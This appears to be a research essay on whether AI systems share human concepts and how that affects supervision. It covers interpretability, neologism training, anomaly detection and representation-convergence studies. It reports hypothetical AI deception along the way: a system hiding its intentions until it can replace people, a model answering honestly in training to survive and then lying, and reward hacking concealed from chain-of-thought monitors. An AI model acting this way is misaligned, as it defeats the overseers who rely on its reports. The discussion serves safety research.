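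If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, agreement about birds or electrons is little evidence of agreement about the concepts a supervisor most needs. A third commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, doubts that reflection makes such a difference. He thinks he could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy to understand without consulting his own experience of understanding. In the same way, a network trained on human text could represent "easy for people to understand" as a fact about people, and this seems likely for any network that predicts people well. A supervisor could then look for that representation, though the network might use a different concept when it evaluates its own plans.

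Wentworth's post presents a starker position than the comment does, though he warns that he is using his own frames and not trying to speak as Yudkowsky would. In his simplified version, where translation fails completely, a powerful system cares at most about its own version of "humans", and would readily replace people with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. It also foresees that its goals will diverge from people's, and hides its long-term intentions until it no longer needs to. Wentworth adds that he actually expects a translation to exist in such a world, but to be very long, and that training would have to reproduce it with great precision.

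Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement was probably more about whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at any intended goal, even when a fairly short translation exists. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate the two problems again in *If AIs are trained on human data*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that human data make human-like concepts more prominent in AI systems, but write that "this doesn't help much", because a system can learn what kindness is without steering towards it. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that today's systems have to understand concepts such as honesty early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Both sides assume that networks learn the common high-stakes concepts, but disagree about how much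 this affects the systems' motivations.

### The interpretability curve

Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has a view in which both camps are right at different levels of capability. Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, with the warning that the post is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. The post includes a sketched curve of how easy models are to interpret as they grow stronger:

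- The simplest models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for instance, each input has one coefficient.
- Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and make do with confused ones.
- Models then become easier again as their concepts become clearer, up to around human level.
- Beyond that, their concepts stay crisp but become alien, and interpretability falls.

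As evidence for the rising part of the curve, Hubinger reports Olah's experience that stronger image classifiers have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. The falling part is a hypothesis, and the post gives no observations to support it. But if the curve is right, researchers who test models below human level will see results improve steadily and could easily assume the improvement continues past the peak.

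Critics object that concepts do not lie on a single scale, so an improving system need not pass through human concepts as the curve assumes. If many sets of concepts work about equally well, a system could go from worse than people to better than people without ever thinking as they do. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* similarly describes how closely an AI system's workings resemble a person's as "a high-dimensional space, not a spectrum". Researchers could test the objection by comparing a weak network's mistakes with those of young children, which should be similar if concepts simply range from worse to better.

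A single system may also be at different points on the curve for different concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts no late fall for concepts of things people can perceive, because once a network has learned to pick out dogs by the features people use, there may be no better way to do it. But an advanced system might replace our theories of fundamental physics, as people have replaced most of theirs since ancient Greece while keeping roughly the same concept of a dog. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised activities, much as "pawn" had no use before someone invented chess.

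This seems to clash with Yudkowsky's guess that electrons are among the concepts AI systems will share with people. The two views are compatible if one separates physics that people have already written down from physics they have yet to discover. On either view, AI systems are fairly likely to share rare concepts that specialists have described well. The essay's argument is mainly about novel concepts, while Yudkowsky's reflective concepts include some that are common and high-stakes.

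Hubinger suspects that the fall at the end of the curve comes from assuming an unaided human supervisor. With AI assistance, he thinks, interpretability could keep rising or at least level off. Christiano and colleagues suggest that such help might require too much computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second system could take far more computation, so a developer in a hurry might have only the predictions.

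## The case that incomplete overlap can be enough

Some researchers accept that AI systems will have concepts people lack, and still expect supervision to work. A supervisor doesn't have to understand everything a system represents, only enough to tell whether its reasoning is dangerous. This middle view combines three claims:

- A supervisor needs to recognise what a system is trying to do, not follow every technical step.
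- People can learn the concepts they lack, or at least name them.
- Software can flag an unfamiliar concept as unfamiliar even when nobody can interpret it.

The claims are independent. If flagging works, for instance, a supervisor could stop a plan that she can neither follow nor learn to follow.

### Recognising intent without the technical detail

A fraud investigator at a company that makes aircraft parts may not know enough metallurgy to judge whether an alloy is safe. But suppose she finds that someone changed the dates on the test reports, that the figures sent to the regulator differ from the ones the engineers use, and that a manager deleted emails the night before an inspection. She can conclude that people are hiding something about the alloy before she knows what is wrong with it.

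She can do this because concealment looks similar in every industry. One person knows a fact that would change how another person acts, and tries to keep the other from learning it. In Christiano and colleagues' example of a vault that guards a diamond, a plan might rely on transistor physics that no person understands. A supervisor could still reject the plan on discovering that the system chose it for what the camera would show and not for where the diamond would be.

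Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide some evidence that incomplete overlap can be enough. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit flaws in their reward functions or manipulate data often say so in their written reasoning. A reader can understand a stated plan to make a test pass without fixing the program, even if they can't understand the program itself. The same paper warns that future models may have incentives to hide such reasoning, for example if they learn that someone is monitoring it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that there are separate limits on what gets from a model's computation into its written reasoning and on what gets from that reasoning to a monitor.

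The comparison with fraud fails because the investigator and the fraudster are both human. The investigator knows that people commit fraud for money, to keep a job or to cover up an earlier mistake, so she knows where to look and which oddities have innocent explanations. An AI system might pursue something no person has ever wanted. A step towards that goal could look pointless to a supervisor, who might dismiss it as a bug.

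Concealment is easier to recognise than motive, since the investigator can notice deleted emails without knowing why anyone deleted them. But a system needs to conceal a harmful plan only if people would otherwise see the harm. If the harm depends on facts that no human knows, the system could describe the plan openly and get it approved. To recognise the intent, the supervisor would then have to find out that the system expects the harm, and she may lack the concepts to do so.

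### Training a new word

The investigator can also ask an engineer to explain the alloy. But no human expert can explain a novel concept, so the explanation has to come from the model or from research on the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat this as a communication problem. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose new words (neologisms) for concepts that only one side has.

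They think larger models will probably widen the gap, because a superhuman system can, by definition, do things that people don't yet know how to do. They also recommend new words for concepts that look familiar. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that the unit may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways they haven't found.

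A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding, which the rest of the network receives when the word appears in a prompt. To create a new word $w$, Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding $E_w$ and put the word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a $w$ answer". They pair each request $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new embedding alone:

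$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour the chosen responses over the rejected ones. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word, and the word can only elicit abilities the model already has.

Two of the paper's three demonstrations use new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. One concerns length. In a test that asked for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, Gemma never met the limits until it was given a new word, after which many more of its responses did. The other concerns variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma picks 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas uniform guessing would pass 99% after 40 guesses. A new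 word for "diverse" made the guesses far more varied.

The third demonstration is closer to what a supervisor needs, because the concept comes from the model. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them. Hewitt and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, so the new word came to mean roughly "good, according to Gemma". A request for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe in this sense produced effusive prose, while a request for an extremely "not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 across 50 "good" responses and 3.2 across 50 "not good" ones.

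The word therefore partly reflects Gemma's preferences, and it combines with ordinary words such as "not" even though training never included the negated form. But the difference in scores is modest. The researchers could also have described the word's meaning beforehand as "responses that Gemma rates highly", so the demonstration doesn't show that the method can recover a concept nobody had thought of.

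To do that, researchers would need pairs of responses that differ in the unknown concept. Gemma's scores provided the contrast in this case, and an unlabelled feature from a sparse autoencoder might provide it in others. *Concept frustration* (2026) suggests detecting a missing concept by looking for relationships between known concepts that contradict what those concepts mean to people. For instance, if a medical model treated a serious illness as a sign of low risk, the missing concept might be "gets intensive care early". Little work of this kind exists so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people readily understand.

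### Asking the model what its word means

A name lets people refer to a concept without understanding it, so Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's method still leaves the supervisor needing a definition. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried asking the model for one. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and deliberately wrong answers, and scored each word by how far it moved a small Gemma model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

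$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

The average was 92%. Gemma then answered a series of questions about each word, and a second model summarised its answers. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma described responses that were "like a digital shrug", although its training had included no description of the concept.

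A model can easily invent a definition, so the researchers tested each summary by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the behaviour stayed the same. The summaries closed 83% of the gap on average, ranging from 32% for overusing the word "like" to 127% for wrong answers. When the researchers asked for one-word synonyms instead, the best one for each concept closed only 39% of the gap on average.

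Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently share an association between "lack" and brevity that people don't have.

This is a problem for supervisors, because they need a definition that gives a person the right expectations, and the check measures whether a definition has the right effect on a model. "Lack" does fairly well on the check but would not give a person the right expectations.

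Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also let the model respond to the new words but not write them, so it could not use one to warn a supervisor. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the numbers a model uses to write a word as well as those it uses to read it, which could in principle remove this limit.

### Models as teachers

A definition may be too short to convey a difficult concept. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should teach people over a long conversation. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, volunteers explanations and adapts them, so that the user understands the model better. They contrast this with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal parts without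 its help.

A good teacher picks material slightly beyond what the student can manage alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess system that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles that lead towards a superhuman concept. Grandmasters have already learned some concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, though not through conversation.

One way to test whether the lesson worked is to ask the student to predict new cases. Let $c = f(x, y)$ record whether the model's concept applies to an input $x$ and output $y$. The student sees $x$ and $y$ and guesses $\hat{c}$, and the score is how often $\hat{c} = c$. This test would expose a misleading definition such as "lack", because people who relied on it would guess badly. But scoring the guesses requires the true value of $c$. When nobody can obtain it, Kim and colleagues would instead measure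 whether the student gets better at a task, such as winning chess games. There is rarely such a convenient test for dangerous concepts. A student who succeeds on ordinary cases may also still fail on unusual ones, as the two reporters in the vault example show.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit deceptive models, since a conversation can miss important behaviour, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes uses. Even a cooperative model often can't explain why it behaves as it does. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the path the conversation takes, and that a fluent explanation may not match the computation behind the answer.

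One of their proposals would combine the two approaches. Researchers would change a model's internal activations while it explains what is happening, and a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what they observe. The investigator similarly checks a manager's account against the company's records. The proposal is still hypothetical, and it depends on whether researchers can interpret enough of the activations to spot a contradiction.

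### Flagging what nobody can interpret

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require a definition. It looks for outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, whether or not anyone understands those reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, developed the idea in response to the vault problem. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. Researchers find an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings produce the picture in those cases. They then test whether the same explanation accounts for the picture under a new plan.

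Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation for that, that the camera keeps receiving light from the same stable object, no longer applies. The detector could flag the plan without having a concept of a fake. In principle it could also catch an attack based on unknown physics, which a reporter that imitates human beliefs would miss.

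More generally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. For a new case $x^*$, the detector estimates how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary in the trusted set. ARC doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and concedes that it may be impossible to find explanations for large models.

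Existing detectors use simpler substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to identify uses of the faulty rule among hard questions. One detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on the easy questions, which is close to counting unfamiliar concepts.

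Johnston and colleagues measure each detector by the probability that it scores a random anomalous case higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The feature-counting detector averaged about 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and reached 0.998 on addition. But when Llama had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors averaged only 0.53, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for that task. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection had looked easier in an earlier version of the test with only two names, probably because the detectors were responding to the unfamiliar name rather than the unfamiliar reasoning.

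Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results without examining activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and observe whether its error on the new output rises and falls with its errors on trusted examples, as it should if the same mechanism produces both. They tested the method on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and a trigger sets off. It scored at least 0.98 on the same scale and worked even when the attacker had disguised the activations. However, a planted backdoor may be easier to separate from normal processing than a system's ordinary planning ability directed at a harmful goal.

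A flag also doesn't show whether the unfamiliar concept is dangerous. A useful new idea in chemistry could trigger the same flag as a new way around a safeguard. Keenan and colleagues would pass flagged cases to interpretability researchers, who may not be able to interpret them either. A developer could instead block every flagged action, but would then lose many of the system's most original ideas. ARC notes that shutting a system down and retraining it on the flagged case may be enough in some situations, but not where a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe or where nobody can judge the case.

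### The assumption behind each claim

Recognising intent works only if a dangerous plan contains an aim or an act of concealment that people would recognise, and if that part of the plan appears in something the supervisor can read. These conditions can hold even if a system uses thousands of alien concepts in chemistry, but a single alien concept in its reasons for choosing a plan could be enough to violate them.

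For teaching to work, somebody has to be able to learn the concept before the decision is due, and to check the lesson without relying on the model's honesty. A chess player can spend months on a new idea and test it in games, but a supervisor who has to approve an action within minutes would need to have learned the relevant concepts in advance.

Flagging assumes that the trusted cases are free of the dangerous mechanism and that the detector can tell a new mechanism from an old one in a new setting. Deception makes both assumptions doubtful. ARC considers a model that predicts accurately during training only because it wants to survive, and starts giving false answers once these would help a robot rebellion. The model has the same goal in both periods, so a detector that accepted "the model is pursuing its goal" as the normal reason for its behaviour would raise no alarm. ARC hopes to distinguish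 the two periods by what makes the answers vary. During training, the model consistently reports its beliefs about the world honestly, so its answers vary with those beliefs, whereas during the rebellion they vary with what it wants people to believe.

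## Whether measured convergence reaches fine distinctions

A supervisor who relies on partial overlap between her concepts and an AI system's needs to know how fine that overlap is. They may both separate honest answers from dishonest ones but disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is closer to a lie or to a tactful omission. Most of the evidence on fine agreement comes from comparing vision models with language models, because the web has millions of captioned images and larger collections allow finer tests.

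### Overlap in larger collections

Koepke and colleagues used the same 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues, but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, starting with a million Wikipedia images and then using 15 million captioned web images from LAION. Before searching, they removed near-identical images and repeated captions, since a copy of an item would be its nearest neighbour in any model.

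As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k = 10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k = 1$. Most of the matches Koepke and colleagues show from the larger collections are near-copies that their filter missed.

Matching ten nearest neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection, so the same fall might occur for any two models. To check, Koepke and colleagues compared models that take the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59–62% of items, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35–45%, whatever the size of the collection. DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision models from different families, agreed less, but their agreement was also fairly stable. For image–text pairs, agreement still fell when they used larger models, other model families or captions of nearly 500 words, and when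 they chose new layers for each collection.

The image–text score hardly changes as the collection grows if the neighbours are always the nearest 1% of items, which is 10,000 in a collection of a million. The original score of Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%, so it measured agreement at this coarse level.

Part of the fall may come from the measure. A caption such as "a red car in a street" fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect on data with up to 12 generated pictures per caption. As they added pictures, the overlap at $k = 10$ dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely moved. The overlap dropped because the vision model returned other pictures of the same caption, while the language model had to return different captions. Any large web collection contains many captions that fit each other's pictures. The same-input comparison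 can't rule out this explanation, because both models in such a pair receive the same items.

### Agreement within and between categories

Measures that don't count nearest neighbours avoid this problem. Koepke and colleagues applied them to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, with captions by Google's Gemini. They compared the image–text scores with the agreement between two vision models, which serves as a realistic maximum.

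| Measure | Image–text score as a share of the score between vision models |
|---|---|
| CKA, which the broadest differences dominate | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pairs of photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA over pairs within one category | 77–85% |

Agreement does not simply fade as distinctions become finer, since the models agree much more on the order within a category than on the order over all pairs. This is probably because the two figures count different pairs. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, only about one pair in a thousand falls within a category. The 51–58% for all pairs therefore reflects almost entirely how the models order photographs of different things, for instance whether a particular terrier is closer to a particular tractor or to a particular teapot. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the photographs in each category and compared the averages, RSA was 0.79,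 about 84% of the 0.94 for the vision pair that agreed least. The models therefore agree fairly well on how categories relate and on the order within them, and least on where an individual photograph lies relative to unrelated things.

This is more encouraging for a supervisor than the collapse in nearest-neighbour overlap, since she needs to tell similar cases apart and can usually ignore how unrelated things compare. But many ImageNet categories are narrow, such as single breeds of dog. The order of images within one probably depends mostly on pose, background and lighting, which a caption can describe in a few words. The 77–85% within categories is also a share of the maximum, so it can be high because the maximum is low, even if raw agreement is no higher there.

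To locate the agreement within the representation, Koepke and colleagues also kept only the few directions along which each model's activations vary most and recomputed RSA. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions account for only 27% of the variation in one model and 31% in the other. Adding the remaining directions lowered agreement by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models, so those directions aren't noise. They carry finer detail that models of the same kind order consistently, but vision models order it differently from language models.

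Longer captions narrow the gap, but the gains stop at 100–250 words, although Gemini wrote captions of up to about 1,000. This suggests that captions leaving out details that the vision model captures are not the only cause of the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise the same information differently. There is some doubt about this, because their method averages a language model's activations over every word of a caption, which may blur the details when a caption has hundreds of words. The averages do preserve plenty of consistent detail, since language models from different families agree on the order within categories at 0.94–0.98 when given the same captions, but some of that detail may concern the wording rather than the scene.

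### Whether stronger models agree more

A gap between current models would matter less if it were closing. Huh and colleagues had found that better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 language models from that work and used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer ones, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. They scored the predictions with

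$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a new model's agreement with DINOv2, $\hat{a}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{a}$ the average of the new models. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have been more accurate.

The older models' trend did not extend to newer models when ability was measured by science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge or logic ($R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58). The newer models were better at these tasks but agreed with DINOv2 no more than the strongest older ones did. The trend partly continued for two tests closer to plain text prediction ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49), but under corrected versions of RSA and CKA it failed for those too. It also depended on a coarse test of agreement, since in the collection of a million images, stronger language models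 agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1% of items but not on the nearest ten items.

The plateau might be due to the vision side, which Koepke and colleagues held fixed. It appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but a better vision model trained differently might still raise the scores. The language models were open models with about 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the result doesn't cover the strongest systems of 2026.

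### Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances

Gröger and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about close neighbours. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia items and corrected the similarity scores for chance and for the search over layers. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose that networks converge on which items are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

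The 0.85 is a correlation with ability and not the share of common neighbours, which remains low.

Gröger and colleagues also show that uncorrected CKA is inflated even for models that do share something. Suppose each item $i$ has a part $u_i$ that both models represent, and parts $v_i$ and $w_i$ that only one of them does:

$$x_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,u_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_i, \qquad y_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,u_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,w_i$$

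All three parts are random and independent. The true CKA is $\rho^2$, which is 0.25 if half of the variation is shared. But if the number of items stays fixed and the number of activations grows, the measured CKA approaches 1. With enough random activations, every item is about equally far from every other in both models, so the two tables of similarities match regardless of how much the models share. Larger models usually have more activations, which makes them look more alike.

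After correction, a version of CKA that responds only to close items showed no agreement. The models in the study therefore agreed to some extent on which items are close, but not on how close they are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this last distinction matters more than the one between local and global structure. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a comparison of the two can't show which difference is responsible. You and colleagues add a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n - 1$ links that connects all $n$ items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees:

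$$\frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n - 1}$$

All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher. Across the pairs, the score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap. You et al. conclude that agreement on relations extends to global structure.

The two measures are partly dependent, because the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This partly explains a high correlation between the tree-based measure and nearest-neighbour overlap. The tree connects every item in the collection, but it gives little information about how far apart two distant categories are.

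To add distances, You and colleagues multiply each shared link by a weight that falls as the models' distances for it diverge:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models, rescaled to be comparable. A smaller $\tau$ makes the comparison stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$. The neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these three settings, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

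One would expect these figures if distances for shared links typically differed by about 10 or 15%, a small difference for many purposes. You and colleagues accept that a stricter test must lower the scores, and base their argument on the trend. The advantage of larger models shrinks as the test becomes stricter, so extra capacity does not seem to make the distances match. They found the same pattern for video and text.

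### Why the conclusions differ

Two representations can agree on which items are neighbours, disagree on the distances between them, and fail to match in finer detail. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues both looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is the nearest 1%. In a collection of 15 million, ten neighbours are the nearest 0.00007%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is another measure of coarse structure. Their own score for the nearest 1% is also stable, so the measurements are consistent, and the disagreement is about whether the nearest 1% should count as local.

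The nearest 1% is a coarse measure for someone supervising an AI agent. If the items were a million different actions by the agent, the 1% closest to an act of sabotage would contain 10,000 others, many of which could be harmless work on the same files.

Researchers still disagree about global structure. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that models converge on it, but they used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and uneven. Even between language models from different families, agreement on those captions was only 0.75. When Koepke and colleagues gave the same 1,024 images longer captions, the corrected RSA between images and text rose from 0.48 to 0.64 before levelling off. The models therefore share more global structure than the short captions reveal, even if stronger models don't share more of it.

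### Hard problems and untrained networks

Similarity between language models may also have little to do with understanding. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They sorted the problems by how many of 14 models solved them. CKA, a measure of how similar the models' internal representations are, averaged 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones, which at least ten solved. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed a similar gap.

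Usama and Chang suggest that models fall back on similar, uninformative processing when they fail. If models instead agreed because they had found the same correct account of the world, agreement should be highest where they succeed. Attention weights determine how much a language model draws on each word of a prompt, and these weights were more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved. An even spread leaves less room for each model's own strategy. This evidence is correlational, and Usama and Chang did not test whether changing the spread changes how similar the models are.

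The result also varies a lot by subject. Hard problems scored higher than easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics they scored lower, at 0.76 against 0.89. The four differences average only about 0.02, so the data show little sign of a general pattern. Usama and Chang propose that successful models converge in arithmetic because it has few correct methods, but they offered this explanation after seeing the data.

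The CKA scores are uncorrected and probably inflated, because each group contains only about 200 problems while the models have thousands of activations. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this bias, and it was also higher for the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), so the direction of the overall result is more certain than its size.

A more serious concern is that Usama and Chang found higher similarity among networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, than among trained models. Average CKA was 0.864 for the random networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435, so the bias in CKA can't be the whole explanation. Untrained networks with similar designs still receive the same text, and two prompts with similar words or layout will produce similar activations in each of them.

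Shuffling the items would not remove this effect, because it corrects for coincidence and not for what the inputs have in common. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless it exceeds the score of untrained networks with the same designs. The problem probably affects comparisons between images and text less, since a photograph and its caption have little in common before a network has learned anything.

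Usama and Chang also found that agreement between models depends on the stage of processing. They trained a probe to predict from each layer whether the model would answer correctly, and split the layers at the point where the probe first beat chance. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models may therefore process a problem in similar ways at first and then reason about it differently, which would make it harder for a supervisor to apply lessons about dangerous reasoning from one model to another. Less worryingly, the drop may occur because later layers prepare the next word, and the models divide text into words and word fragments differently.

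### Fine distinctions, rare concepts and people

None of these four studies measures agreement on rare concepts. A distinction can be fine but common, like that between a lie and an exaggeration, or coarse but rare, like that between an okapi and a car. The problems in Usama and Chang's hard group aren't necessarily rare either. Some concern popular misconceptions, and "hard" only means that few of the tested models, all from 2023 and 2024, got them right.

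A larger collection may test rare concepts least strictly, because it mostly adds more of what is already common on the web. Before Koepke and colleagues removed repeats, the most frequent captions in their LAION sample were "Patent Drawing" and "Throw Pillow". Among 15 million images, the ten nearest neighbours of a cushion are other, almost identical cushions. An obscure surgical instrument may still have only loosely similar neighbours, so its test remains coarse. The fall to 0.008 is an average over both kinds of item.

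Extending findings about image and text models to people and AI systems is just as uncertain. Koepke and colleagues compare their models to the animals described by the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, each of which lives in its own perceptual world. The tick, for example, senses differences in temperature, and the bat senses echoes. A vision model trained without text and a language model trained without images are an extreme case. People both see and read, and language models learn from what people write, so a person and a language model may share fine distinctions that an image model lacks, particularly social ones such as the difference between a promise and a prediction. They may also differ in ways that no comparison between two networks can reveal, because a person's concepts depend on having a body and on what she wants.

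## Which concepts people and models organise alike

Researchers compare people with models by giving both the same task, because they can't read a person's concepts from activations. In the odd-one-out task used to build the THINGS similarity table, a person picks the least similar of three pictured objects. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar activations and count the third as the network's choice. Most studies use the 1,854 THINGS objects.

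### The human ceiling

A network that guesses at random matches a person's choice a third of the time. Even an ideal network can't match every choice, because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out in "cat, dog, candelabra", but "knife, table, candelabra" has no obvious answer. The THINGS researchers therefore collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. If 15 of the 25 people pick the knife, the most a model can match is 60% of the answers, by also picking the knife. Over all 1,000 triplets, the highest possible accuracy is about 67%.

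Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues measured how close vision models came to this ceiling in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022). A network's raw similarities may give too much weight to properties that people ignore, so they also fitted a linear transformation to some of the human judgments and tested it on new objects. With this adjustment, models trained on images with text reached 60–61.5%, as did a very large model trained on a private collection of labelled images. The image–text models scored about the same whether they were trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so more data alone seemed unlikely to close the gap.

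A score of 61.5% is almost six points below the ceiling. A model could get this score by making small mismatches across all the triplets, or by matching people as well as possible on 83% of them and guessing on the other 17%.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues grouped the triplets by the property that best explained the human choice, such as being an animal or a vehicle, to see where models and people differed. Models recovered food and animals well but did worse on sports equipment and royal objects, especially if trained only on ImageNet. On sports triplets where people should agree strongly, the ImageNet models made many errors and the image–text models almost none, so the weakness probably came from the training data rather than a limit on what networks can represent.

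Properties that explained fewer human choices were also harder to predict from the activations. A property that few objects share explains few choices, so agreement may weaken for concepts that apply to few things. But such properties also provide fewer examples for fitting the prediction, and some of them, such as being sports equipment, are not rare on the web.

### The same choice for different reasons

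A model can pick the same odd one out as a person but base the choice on different properties of the objects. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind 4.7 million human choices and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They scored each object on a list of properties, choosing the properties and scores that best predicted the choices. They needed 68 properties for people and 70 for the network.

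The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. Individual properties matched at up to 0.80, though most matched less closely. People relied mainly on what an object is or what it is for, while VGG-16 relied more on how it looks. Four other networks also relied more on appearance, although this was less true of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

Mahner and colleagues checked the labels for the network's properties in three standard ways: they highlighted the parts of a picture that raised a score, generated new pictures that maximised it, and changed colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely supported the labels. But when they compared the network's scores on a property that seemed to mean "animal" with people's scores on the corresponding property, some animals scored very low in the network, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The label fitted the highest-scoring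 pictures but failed on others, a problem similar to Fodor's example of a mental state that is labelled "dog" but also responds to horses in poor light.

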